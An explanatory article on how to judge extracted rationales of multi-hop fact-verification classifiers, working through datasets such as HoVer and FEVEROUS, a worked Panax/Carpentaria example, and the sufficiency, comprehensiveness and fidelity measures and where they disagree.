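# Faithfulness and consistency as criteria for evaluating explanations of multi-hop text classifiers

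## What is a multi-hop classifier, and what is an extracted explanation of one?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Often a phrase or two is enough to determine the label. A multi-hop text classifier handles inputs where it must combine several passages to reach the right label, and each step from one passage to the next is a hop. These classifiers are usually tested on fact verification, where the input is a claim plus some evidence sentences and the label is a verdict on the claim, such as "supports" or "refutes".

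A label alone doesn't help you much in deciding whether to trust it. One common remedy is to extract an explanation from the input. A component called the explainer marks the sentences or words that supposedly produced the label, and researchers call the marked text a rationale. Determining whether the rationale actually produced the label is a separate and difficult problem.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) split multi-hop fact verification into two stages in *Reasoning Paths as Signals*. First, a search system collects evidence step by step, building each new query from the claim and the sentences it has already found. Then a classifier reasons over all the collected evidence and outputs a verdict. Extracted explanations mostly concern the verdict. The collected evidence contains both useful and useless sentences, and the explainer has to pick out the ones that mattered to the verdict.

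Not every fact-checking dataset requires this. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) defines the number of hops in a claim as the number of Wikipedia articles that provide its evidence. By that count, more than 87% of the claims in FEVER, the best-known earlier dataset, have only one hop.

### A claim about Panax and a gulf

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Rationalization for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Multi-granular Explainer*, print an example from the HoVer dataset that shows the structure well. The claim opens with "This organism and Panax are both plant genera" and adds that a gulf bearing the organism's name belongs to the Port McArthur Tidal Wetlands System. The correct label is "supports". Five evidence sentences come with the claim:

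| | Wikipedia article | Content of the sentence | Marked as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Port McArthur Tidal Wetlands System | The wetlands lie on the south-west coast of the Gulf of Carpentaria, in Australia's Northern Territory | Yes |
| E2 | Port McArthur Tidal Wetlands System | The land runs along the coast opposite the Sir Edward Pellew Group of Islands and takes in two river estuaries | No |
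| E3 | Panax | Panax (ginseng) is a genus in the ivy family | Yes |
| E4 | Carpentaria | The carpentaria palm is the only species in the genus Carpentaria | Yes |
| E5 | Sir Edward Pellew Group of Islands | The islands lie in the south-west corner of the Gulf of Carpentaria | No |

The claim is difficult because it never names the organism. A reader has to start from the wetlands, which the claim does name, and use E1 to connect them to the Gulf of Carpentaria. The gulf's name leads to E4, which describes Carpentaria as a genus of palm. E3 provides the other half of the comparison by identifying Panax as a genus too. The reader needs E4 to identify the organism and E3 to compare it with Panax, although a classifier that has already learned about ginseng might not need E3.

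Even with all three sentences, the "supports" label depends on a charitable reading. The reader has to infer from the matching names that the gulf is named after the palm, since that fact is in none of the five sentences. The claim also makes the gulf part of the wetlands, whereas in E1 the wetlands lie on the gulf's coast.

E1, E3 and E4 are the annotated evidence, the sentences that human annotators marked as needed to reach the label. E2 and E5 are noise evidence, sentences that resemble the claim but that the annotators did not mark. E2 comes from the same article as E1 and describes the same wetlands, and E5 contains the words "Gulf of Carpentaria". Any search system that ranks sentences by similarity to the claim, or to E1, would probably return both.

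Si and colleagues define noise evidence as irrelevant to verifying the claim, but that seems too strong here. E2 and E5 together connect the wetlands to the Gulf of Carpentaria without E1, because the wetlands lie opposite certain islands and those islands are in the gulf. A classifier could in principle have used this connection. So "noise" is best understood as "not marked by the annotators", which leaves open what evidence a given classifier used.

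### The datasets

Five datasets recur in this line of research, and they differ in ways that affect how to read the scores.

HoVer has about 26,000 claims. The annotators started from question-answer pairs in the older dataset HotpotQA and rewrote them as claims that draw on two Wikipedia articles. To add a hop, they replaced a name with a description that can only be resolved with another article. In one series of claims, a description of the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season replaces the name of the racing driver Patrick Carpentier. Claims have up to four hops. Most false claims were made by altering true ones, for example by negating them or swapping an entity. Jiang and colleagues began with three labels, but in a check of 100 claims another annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time. They merged "refuted" and "not enough info" into "not supported", which raised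 agreement to 90%. Si and colleagues call the merged label "refutes", which is stronger than the annotators' judgements warrant.

A model can also predict some HoVer labels from the wording of the claim alone. Jiang and colleagues trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on the task. It classified 81.2% of claims correctly when given all the needed evidence and 63.7% when given only the claim, on a set where guessing would score 50%.

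PolitiHop is much smaller and uses real claims. Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, took 500 claims that journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already investigated. Annotators read each PolitiFact article, which averaged 28 sentences, and picked out sets of sentences that were each enough for a verdict of true, half-true or false. A set averages between two and three sentences, and one article can yield several sets. Two annotators worked on each test claim. They agreed more on the verdict than on which sentences supported it, scoring 0.64 and 0.44 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

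LIAR-PLUS also draws on PolitiFact and uses the same three labels, but it is doubtful whether people marked its evidence sentences. Si and colleagues describe the sentence marks in all their datasets as human annotation. Ostrowski and colleagues, who prepared the version that Si and colleagues use, write that LIAR-PLUS contains automatically extracted summaries and no annotation of particular evidence sentences. An example that Si and colleagues print supports the second account. Two of its ten sentences are marked as needed evidence, and one of these is a boilerplate line telling readers where to click for more on how PolitiFact selects facts to check, which a careful annotator is unlikely to have chosen. Agreement with the "annotated evidence" in LIAR-PLUS should therefore count for less than agreement with the annotations in the other datasets.

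*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) adds tables to the evidence. Each of its 87,026 claims comes with evidence from Wikipedia sentences, table cells or both, on average 1.4 sentences and 3.3 cells per claim. One annotator wrote each claim and a different one verified it. A claim is "supported" only if there is evidence for every part of it, but evidence against one part is enough to make it "refuted". A third label is "not enough info". Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022), in *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*, dropped the claims with this third label, saying that they have no reference rationales. Aly and colleagues did ask for evidence for those claims too, in the form of the most relevant information available. Si and colleagues then added retrieved noise until every remaining claim had 20 pieces of evidence.

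MultiRC began as a reading comprehension dataset of about 6,000 questions that each require information from several sentences of a passage. Work on explanations treats it as a classification task in which the classifier reads a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and labels the answer true or false.

The two papers by Si and colleagues give these figures for the versions of the four fact-checking datasets used in their explanation experiments. The averages are for the training portion.

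| Dataset | Labels | Pieces of evidence per claim | Of which annotated as needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | supports, refutes | 5 | 3.04 | 61% |
| PolitiHop | true, half-true, false | 5 | 2.53 | 51% |
| LIAR-PLUS | true, half-true, false | 10 | 3.89 | 39% |
| FEVEROUS | supports, refutes | 20 | 4.85 | 24% |

According to the last column, an explainer that marked every sentence would be right about six times in ten on HoVer and about one time in four on FEVEROUS. A high match with the annotated evidence is therefore much easier to get on HoVer than on FEVEROUS.

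### Rationales, masks and explainers

A rationale can consist of whole sentences or single words. Sentences are easier to read and annotate, and the annotators of these datasets marked sentences or table cells, not words. Words are more precise. In E3, the claim depends on "Panax" and "genus" but not on the name of the plant family. Si and colleagues asked three annotators to go through 150 HoVer claims word by word, to provide a reference for comparing word rationales. The annotators kept about 20% of the text.

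An explainer represents its selection as a mask, a list with a 1 for each item kept and a 0 for each item dropped. The sentence mask that matches the annotated evidence for the Panax claim is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. A word mask works the same way, with one entry per word (strictly, per token, since language models split rare words into fragments). An explainer typically scores each item, then applies a threshold to turn the scores into ones and zeros. The 2024 system of Si and colleagues combines both levels, keeping a word only if the word mask keeps it and the sentence mask keeps its sentence.

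There are two main ways to build an explainer. A post hoc explainer works on a classifier that has already been trained. It leaves the classifier unchanged and learns which parts of the input it can remove while keeping the output roughly the same. In a select-then-predict model, one part selects text and a second part predicts the label from that text alone. In the Panax case, a post hoc explainer has to account for a classifier that received E2 and E5 and may have used them. If the first part of a select-then-predict model drops those two sentences, the second part never receives them. However, the two parts are awkward to train together, because selecting text is a yes-or-no step and ordinary training methods need smooth steps.

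Some older systems use the classifier's attention weights as the explanation instead of using an explainer. These weights control how strongly the classifier draws on each word. Critics object that a word with a low weight may still have influenced the classifier.

Three criteria for judging a rationale come up again and again:

- **Faithfulness**: a rationale made of words from E1, E3 and E4 is faithful if the classifier's "supports" depends on those words and on no other part of the evidence.
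- **Consistency**: if the explainer selects the sentences E1, E3 and E4, its choice is consistent when the words it marks lie in those three sentences and almost none lie in E2 and E5.
- **Plausibility**: the rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, for example because it matches the sentences that annotators marked.

An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail the other. Si and colleagues ran VMASK, a 2020 method that selects words regardless of which sentence they are in, on the Panax claim. It marked words in all five sentences, which fails consistency if E1, E3 and E4 are the selected sentences. But if the classifier did take the detour through the islands, the marks in E2 and E5 might be faithful.

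### Older classifiers and current systems

The classifiers in these explanation experiments are small by present standards. In both of their papers, Si and colleagues build on the base version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, and train it separately for each dataset. Verdict accuracy is 80.0% for HoVer, 83.1% for LIAR-PLUS, 71.6% for PolitiHop and 85.6% for FEVEROUS. Researchers still develop purpose-built models of this kind. For example, a 2025 system by Zheng and colleagues turns the claim and its evidence into a graph, adds one sentence at a time in the order of retrieval, and bases the verdict on the whole sequence of graphs.

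Many newer systems use a large language model as an agent that works through a series of planned steps. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one. Given the Panax claim, such an agent would first ask which organism the claim refers to, look for the answer in the evidence, and write "Carpentaria" into the claim. It would then split the result into simple questions (is Carpentaria a plant genus? is Panax?), answer each from the evidence, and combine the answers into a verdict. ReflectFact also rechecks its steps. If the agent gives the same answer with and without the evidence, it may be relying on memory, so the system makes it answer again and quote the supporting passage. Another check looks for substitutions that hide an error. In one case from the paper, an agent replaced a description of "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with the title *War Dogs*, which removed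 the wrong release year from the claim before it could be checked.

On HoVer, ReflectFact reaches a macro-F1 of 78.5 (a score out of 100 that gives both labels equal weight). GPT-4o-mini, the language model it runs on, scores 74.1 with a single prompt, and DeBERTaV3-NLI, an older model fine-tuned to judge whether one text follows from another, scores 64.2. DeBERTaV3-NLI falls further behind ReflectFact with each extra hop, from about 9 points on two-hop claims to about 22 on four-hop claims. ReflectFact's lead over the single prompt shows no such trend, at 6.6 points for two hops, 3.8 for three and 4.9 for four.

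These numbers are not directly comparable with the RoBERTa classifier's 80.0%, so they don't show that agents have gained nothing. Zhao and colleagues supplied only the needed evidence and measured macro-F1 rather than accuracy, while Si and colleagues trained their classifier on HoVer itself. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, so stronger models would probably do better in the same framework. Unlike a mask, an agent's record of questions and quotations is text that the model wrote, and the verdict may not depend on it.

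## What does it mean for a prediction to depend only on the selected evidence, and how is this tested?

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model used to reach its output. That information is hard to trace in a modern language model, because the model's internal representation of one word can contain information from every other word in the text. A high score on "Carpentaria" in E4 could therefore come partly from the sentences about the islands. Without a faithful explanation, nobody can tell, for example, whether a classifier uses a sensitive feature such as gender.

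Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023), in *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, give a formal version for classifiers that combine several evidence sentences. Their classifier treats the evidence as a graph in which each node xᵢ is one sentence joined to the claim, and links connect all the nodes. An explainer picks a set of sentences, Xₛ, and separately picks a set of words, rᵢ, in each sentence. The rationale is the part of the graph that survives both choices:

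G′ = ({xᵢ ∩ rᵢ : xᵢ ∈ Xₛ}, Aₛ)

Here Aₛ holds the links between the selected sentences. The selection is faithful to a prediction Y if and only if Y depends only on G′.

Taken literally, the definition removes the claim from the input, because the explainer picks words only from the evidence, though Si and colleagues presumably mean the claim to stay. The complete input satisfies the definition trivially, so the definition is only useful alongside a limit on the rationale's length. It also doesn't say what "relies" means, which is most of the difficulty.

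Jain and colleagues did not need to define faithfulness, because their select-then-predict model bases its prediction only on the selected text. Si and colleagues use a post hoc explainer, so they have to find out what text the classifier relied on. They use erasure search, in which they look for the largest part of the input they can remove without changing the verdict and treat the rest as the rationale. They write that this guarantees that the discarded text is unconnected to the prediction. This claim is too strong, because if two parts of the input are each enough for the same verdict, removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged, but they can't both be irrelevant.

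### What the tests assume

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed how researchers evaluate faithfulness. They found no shared formal definition, only tests that researchers had designed for their own papers, and traced these tests to three assumptions.

One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions. Researchers have used this argument against treating attention weights as explanations, by training models that copy another model's predictions but produce different explanations. For multi-hop classifiers, the assumption is doubtful unless "the same predictions" includes predictions on inputs with evidence missing. One classifier might connect the wetlands to the gulf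 through E1 and another through E2 and E5. They could agree on every claim in a test set and disagree only after someone deletes E1.

Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If somebody rewords E5 slightly and the verdict stays the same, the explanation should stay the same too. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption is hard to apply to text, because text is made of discrete words, which can't change by small amounts.

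Deletion tests rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which they don't necessarily endorse. It holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Multi-hop classification violates the independence condition by design. For example, the information in E4 that Carpentaria is a genus helps with the Panax claim only when combined with E1, which connects the wetlands to a gulf of that name. Testers can reduce their dependence on the assumption by deleting sentences as a group instead of one at a time, but this doesn't fully solve the problem.

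The same paper advises against using human judgements or correct labels to test faithfulness. Human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility, since people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Correct labels are unsuitable because an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones. By this standard, a match with the annotated evidence in HoVer is not evidence of faithfulness. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also avoids correct labels when it measures how much removing the rationale degrades a classifier's performance, using the classifier's own full-text predictions as the reference instead.

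How well people perform with the help of an explanation is also a poor measure of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect the model's reasoning.

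Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two must diverge on some inputs. A determined critic can therefore always find a counterexample, and critics had been doing so for one method after another, which Jacovi and Goldberg considered unproductive. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, for a region of inputs, or even for a single input.

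This argument is convincing for explanation methods as a whole, but weaker for a single rationale, since a classifier could actually ignore E2 and E5 on a particular claim. Even then, grading has a practical advantage, because deleting an unimportant sentence usually changes the classifier's output probabilities slightly.

### Enough, or needed?

Even if faithfulness is a matter of degree, it still has to be defined. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the requirement itself "vague and incomplete". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, agree and identify a source of the vagueness. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate, but a set of highlighted sentences isn't a definite claim. Someone who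 sees E1, E3 and E4 highlighted could conclude that these sentences are enough for the verdict, or that the verdict needs them.

These are different claims, although elementary logic makes them look like two sides of one coin. In logic, if x is sufficient for y, then y is necessary for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that causes don't behave like this, and uses two probabilities from the literature on causation:

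- nec(x, y) is the probability that y would not have happened without x, given that both happened.
- suf(x, y) is the probability that y would happen if x were introduced, given that neither happened.

Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a lit match may be needed to start a fire but not be enough if the wood is wet.

In 2022, Si and colleagues' work on multi-hop fact verification described a rationale as a part of the input that the model needs, because removing it makes performance drop dramatically. Their 2023 definition requires the prediction to rely entirely on the rationale, but its test checks only whether the rationale is enough to make the prediction.

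### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, including MultiRC and FEVER, and gave a formula for each claim. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label on the full input x, and let R be the rationale. When the input changes, p is still the probability of that original label.

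sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

Sufficiency measures whether the rationale is enough for the prediction. If it is, the classifier should be about as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text, so a small number is good. Comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction depends on the rationale. If it does, removing the rationale should make the classifier much less confident, so a large number is good. A negative sufficiency means the classifier became more confident without the rest of the text. A negative comprehensiveness means it became more confident without the rationale, which would be odd if the rationale were the reason for its prediction.

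Both formulas measure how the classifier handles altered text, and researchers have to infer from this how it handled the original. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) treats sufficiency as a key measure but warns that the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Three sentences, two classifiers

Suppose a claim comes with three evidence sentences, A, B and C. The classifier gives its label a probability of 0.95 when given all three, 0.93 when given less text that still meets its condition for the label, and 0.50 otherwise.

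The "and" classifier needs both A and B, like a proper multi-hop reasoner, while either one is enough for the "or" classifier.

| Classifier | Rationale | Probability with rationale alone | Probability without rationale | Sufficiency (small is good) | Comprehensiveness (large is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | {A} | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| And | {A, B} | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
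| Or | {A} | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Or | {A, B} | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Either | {A, B, C} | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

For the "and" classifier, the rationale {A} leaves out one hop, sentence B. Its comprehensiveness is still 0.45, the same as for {A, B}, because removing one necessary sentence lowers the predicted probability as much as removing both. Only sufficiency shows that B is missing, so an evaluation that reported comprehensiveness alone would score the incomplete rationale as highly as the complete one.

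The "or" classifier has the reverse problem. The rationale {A} has a good sufficiency score of 0.02, the same as {A, B}, but a poor comprehensiveness score, also 0.02, because B still supports the prediction after A is removed. A reader who looked only at sufficiency might conclude that the prediction depended only on A, when B could have produced it equally well and may have done so.

The table also shows that the linearity assumption fails badly here, because the separate effects of deleting A and B don't add up to their joint effect for either classifier. For the "and" classifier, deleting either sentence alone causes a drop of 0.45, and so does deleting both. For the "or" classifier, deleting either sentence alone causes a drop of 0.02, while deleting both causes a drop of 0.45.

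Together, the two measures catch the bad rationales in this example, but they don't penalize the useless sentence C, since {A, B, C} scores at least as well as {A, B} on both. Good scores also don't show that a classifier combined its evidence, because {A, B} gets identical scores for the two classifiers. To find that out, a tester would have to try A and B separately.

The detour in the Panax example also means that two different rationales can get the same scores. Suppose a classifier requires E4 and a connection from the wetlands to the gulf, either through E1 or through E2 and E5 together. With the same three probabilities, and ignoring E3, the rationales {E1, E4} and {E2, E4, E5} both score 0.02 on sufficiency and 0.45 on comprehensiveness, although they describe different chains of reasoning. The high comprehensiveness comes entirely from E4, which both contain, so a high score for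 a rationale doesn't mean that every sentence in it contributed to the score.

A sufficient rationale and a necessary one can differ, but they usually overlap. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as sufficient if keeping only that set holds the output within a margin ε of the original, and as necessary if removing it brings the output within ε of what the model outputs with no information. The paper proves that a sufficient set shares at least one element with every necessary set if ε is less than half the gap between the full-input and no-information outputs, and if the sufficient set stays sufficient when other text is added back.

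The two sets must overlap. Otherwise, removing the needed set would leave the other intact, and the output would have to be close to both ends of the gap at once. For the "and" classifier, {A, B} is enough and {A} is needed, while for the "or" classifier, {A} is enough and {A, B} is needed.

### Dependent and redundant evidence in real datasets

Both patterns seem to occur in real data. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) removed words at random from human-marked rationales, increasing the share removed from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and plotted how the two measures changed.

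If the parts of a rationale depend on each other, sufficiency should worsen quickly as parts are moved back to the remaining text, because losing one part breaks the combination. Comprehensiveness should worsen more slowly, because the returned parts are no use on their own. If the parts are redundant, sufficiency should worsen slowly, because the parts still in the rationale are enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness should worsen quickly, because returning a single part to the remaining text is enough to restore the prediction.

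With RoBERTa as the classifier, MultiRC showed the dependent pattern, while three single-text tasks, two on film reviews and one on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, showed the redundant one. On FEVER, both measures fell fast. Carton and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a concise rationale in their table, but as a sign of irrelevance in their text. They suggest that MultiRC differs from FEVER because its rationales consist of several sentences that depend on each other, while each FEVER rationale is one continuous snippet.

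This is reasonable evidence that "and" structures matter outside invented examples, but it doesn't prove that RoBERTa was combining sentences. Carton and colleagues removed random words, so some of the dependence may be between words within one sentence. They also used only six datasets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the task type from the effects of other differences, such as the instructions annotators received.

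### Averages over rationale lengths

Many explainers output a score for every word and leave open where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues handle this in two ways. The simple way is to keep as many top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average for that dataset. The other is to try several lengths and average the results:

average comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σₖ [p(x) − p(x without Rₖ)], for k = 0 to |B|

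Rₖ contains the highest-scoring words up to cut-off k, and |B| is the number of cut-offs. ERASER uses five, at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The sum has one more term because it starts at k = 0, where the rationale is presumably empty. Average sufficiency is calculated the same way, but uses Rₖ alone instead of the text without Rₖ. DeYoung and colleagues call these measures the area over the perturbation curve, after a similar method for testing which regions of an image mattered to a classifier.

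Averaging removes the need to pick one length, but it puts explanations of multi-hop classifiers at a disadvantage. For the "and" classifier discussed earlier, no ranking of the sentences is better than A, B, C. Its sufficiency is 0.45 for the top sentence and 0.02 for the top two, for an average of 0.235. The first value is high because the classifier needs two sentences. Similarly, the top 1% of words will rarely be enough for a claim with four hops. The absolute values therefore mean little without something to compare them to.

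For this reason, ERASER also reports the scores of random rankings. These are the results on MultiRC and FEVER, for a classifier that combines BERT with an older type of neural network:

| Ranking method | MultiRC comprehensiveness | MultiRC sufficiency | FEVER comprehensiveness | FEVER sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.077 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
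| LIME | 0.213 | −0.079 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the representation of each word. LIME runs the classifier on many altered versions of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs. On FEVER, attention weights did no better than chance on sufficiency and barely better on comprehensiveness. LIME did much better than the other methods on both datasets, which is partly to be expected because it ranks words by how the classifier responds to altered text, and the two measures are based on the same kind of response.

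LIME's negative sufficiency on MultiRC means that the classifier was, on average, more confident when given only LIME's top words than when given the whole passage. This may be due more to the classifier, which reached a macro-F1 of only 0.655, than to LIME.

An average over a dataset also hides the differences between inputs that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to make visible. A mean sufficiency of 0.09 over 100 claims could come from a drop of 0.09 on every claim, or from no drop on 80 claims and a drop of 0.45 on the other 20, where the selected evidence is missing a hop. In the second case, the explainer does well on most claims but badly on one in five, and a user would want to know which ones.

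### Correcting for what the classifier does with no text

A classifier that favours one label will often predict it even when the input is empty. Carton and colleagues describe a harmless Wikipedia comment ending "have a good one". Annotators had highlighted nothing in it because it contained no attack. The classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty input, so the empty rationale had near-perfect sufficiency.

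To correct for this, they measure the drop in probability between the full input and an empty one, which they call the null difference, N:

N = max(0, p(x) − p(empty input))

They then divide by it. They also set negative drops to zero and reverse the direction of sufficiency, so that larger is better for both measures. If S is the sufficiency drop and C the comprehensiveness drop, their formulas reduce to:

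normalised sufficiency = 1 − S/N

normalised comprehensiveness = C/N

They clip both results to lie between 0 and 1. If an empty input also gives 0.50 in the three-sentence example, N is 0.45. For the "and" classifier, {A} then scores 0 on normalised sufficiency and 1 on normalised comprehensiveness, and {A, B} scores 0.96 and 1. The correction changes little here because the classifier does not favour a label when the input is empty. Suppose a different classifier gives "supports" a probability of 0.95 with all the evidence and 0.85 with none. A rationale that brings it to 0.87 has a sufficiency of 0.08, which looks good. Its normalised sufficiency is only 0.2, because the rationale recovers a fifth of the 0.10 that the evidence adds to the probability.

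On FEVER, before the correction, removing the human-marked evidence damaged "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. After the correction, the damage was about equal, which suggests that the gap arose because the classifier leaned towards "supports" by default. On MultiRC, a similar gap between the labels remained after the correction, so a default label couldn't explain it.

The FEVER rationales in this study include the claim, so the empty input apparently lacks both the claim and the evidence. A baseline that kept the claim would show how much the evidence adds to the claim alone. That comparison seems more useful for fact verification datasets like HoVer, where some labels can be predicted from the wording of the claim.

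Normalised scores also become unstable when N is small. If the evidence contributes only 0.01 to the probability, a change of 0.005 moves the score by half its range. Normalising also doesn't generally make scores comparable between classifiers. Carton and colleagues tracked the normalised scores of human rationales while RoBERTa was training. Its accuracy levelled off after one pass through the data, but the scores kept fluctuating, sometimes enough to change which of two explanation methods would score higher in a close comparison.

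### Fidelity

Si and colleagues use a different measure. A classifier first produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Fidelity is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the logits on the full input G and the logits on the rationale G′:

fidelity = ‖f(G) − f(G′)‖₂

A score of zero is ideal. The term has other meanings in this literature. Carton and colleagues use it for sufficiency and comprehensiveness together, and other researchers use it for how often a simplified model makes the same decisions as the original.

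Like sufficiency, fidelity compares the classifier's output on the full input with its output on the rationale alone, but fidelity covers every label, not only the predicted one. It also grows whenever the logits change, even if the classifier becomes more confident, whereas sufficiency would fall. Finally, fidelity is more sensitive when the classifier is nearly certain. With two labels, when the probability of one falls from 0.999 to 0.99, a drop of only 0.009, the gap between their logits shrinks from 6.9 to 4.6.

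Using logits to measure fidelity has a drawback, because in most classifiers only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Suppose the logits for "supports" and "refutes" are 2.94 and 0 on the full input, and 5.94 and 3 on the rationale. The probability of "supports" is 0.95 both times, so sufficiency is zero, but fidelity is 4.24, which seems terrible. Fidelity also has no upper limit or fixed scale, so a value that is good for one classifier may be bad for another.

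In the three-sentence example, suppose that the logit of the predicted label changes and the other stays at zero. For the "and" classifier, {A} has a fidelity of 2.94 and {A, B} has 0.36, so fidelity detects the missing hop. For the "or" classifier, both rationales have a fidelity of 0.36, so fidelity does not show that B could have produced the verdict without A.

Si and colleagues say that fidelity measures sufficiency, but their definition of faithfulness requires more. A verdict that relies entirely on {A} should change when A is removed, and fidelity doesn't test this. A good fidelity score is therefore evidence that the rationale is enough, but it doesn't show whether the classifier also used something else. Si and colleagues kept both the definition and the measure in their 2024 paper.

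### When the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure can matter. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if this happens for at least one model and input. Their proof uses an artificial model with four input features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Each explanation marks two features.

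| Marked features | Output with these alone | Output without them | Sufficiency (small is good) | Comprehensiveness (large is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Marking features 2 and 3 is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, where lower is better (13 against 14 for features 3 and 4). Marking features 3 and 4 is more faithful by comprehensiveness, where higher is better (19 against 15). Dividing the outputs by 20 turns them into probabilities and leaves both rankings unchanged.

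The proof includes a third measure, explanation infidelity, which applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It tests whether these numbers predict how the output responds to changes in the input, which here means removing one feature at a time. Removing features 1 to 4 individually lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so an explanation with those numbers gets a perfect score. But its top two features, 1 and 2, are the worst pair in the table by both other measures. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three features are present, but very little when only feature 2 is present.

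This is an existence proof, so it doesn't measure how often such reversals happen. All the sufficiency scores in it are also very poor. The two better ones correspond to drops in probability of 0.65 and 0.70, and a sensible user would reject both explanations.

Multi-hop evidence can produce a starker case, however. Suppose there are four sentences and a classifier accepts either A with B or C with D, using the same probabilities as before. The rationale {A, B} has a sufficiency of 0.02 and a comprehensiveness of only 0.02, because C and D still support the prediction when A and B are removed. {A, C} scores 0.45 on both metrics, because it contains neither full pair and removing it breaks both. The metrics therefore rank the two rationales in opposite orders, with sufficiency strongly favoring {A, B} and comprehensiveness strongly favoring {A, C}. Evidence of this kind occurs in PolitiHop,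 where one article can contain several sets of sentences that each justify the verdict.

Shanklin and colleagues explain such disagreements by breaking each measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form and sort them into three families. The first tests whether an explanation's scores match the changes in output, the second whether disturbing the marked features changes the output, and the third whether the marked features maintain the output without the others. In their view, the measures share one idea of faithfulness, that an explanation's claim about the model's behaviour should be correct, but differ in which claim they test. If so, better measurement won't resolve the disagreements, because someone still has to decide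 which claim the explanation is supposed to make, given what people will use it for.

They may overstate the agreement. Their framework includes only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so those measures naturally share a standard based on outputs. A researcher who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject all eight measures. Still, their advice to choose between sufficiency and comprehensiveness by starting from how the explanation will be used seems right.

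Their case study concerns American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits joint effects evenly, so it credits the first two factors with 2 each, and a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

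This is the "and" classifier in another setting. Shanklin and colleagues also consider the "or" version, in which either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. When both are present, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so testing one correction at a time would identify neither factor.

Readers of a fact-checking verdict can want different things from a rationale. Someone who wants to check the verdict without reading the whole PolitiFact article needs a sufficient set of sentences, and if there are two such sets, either will do. An editor who learns that one source was wrong wants to know whether the verdict still stands. A rationale with perfect sufficiency could mislead the editor if they took it to mean that the verdict depended on that source.

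## What does it mean for selected and unselected evidence to be separated?

An explainer that marks both sentences and words can make two selections that contradict each other. In the Panax example, it might select E1, E3 and E4 as the sentences behind the verdict but also mark the words "Gulf of Carpentaria" in E5. A reader couldn't tell whether E5 mattered. Consistency requires that the two selections agree.

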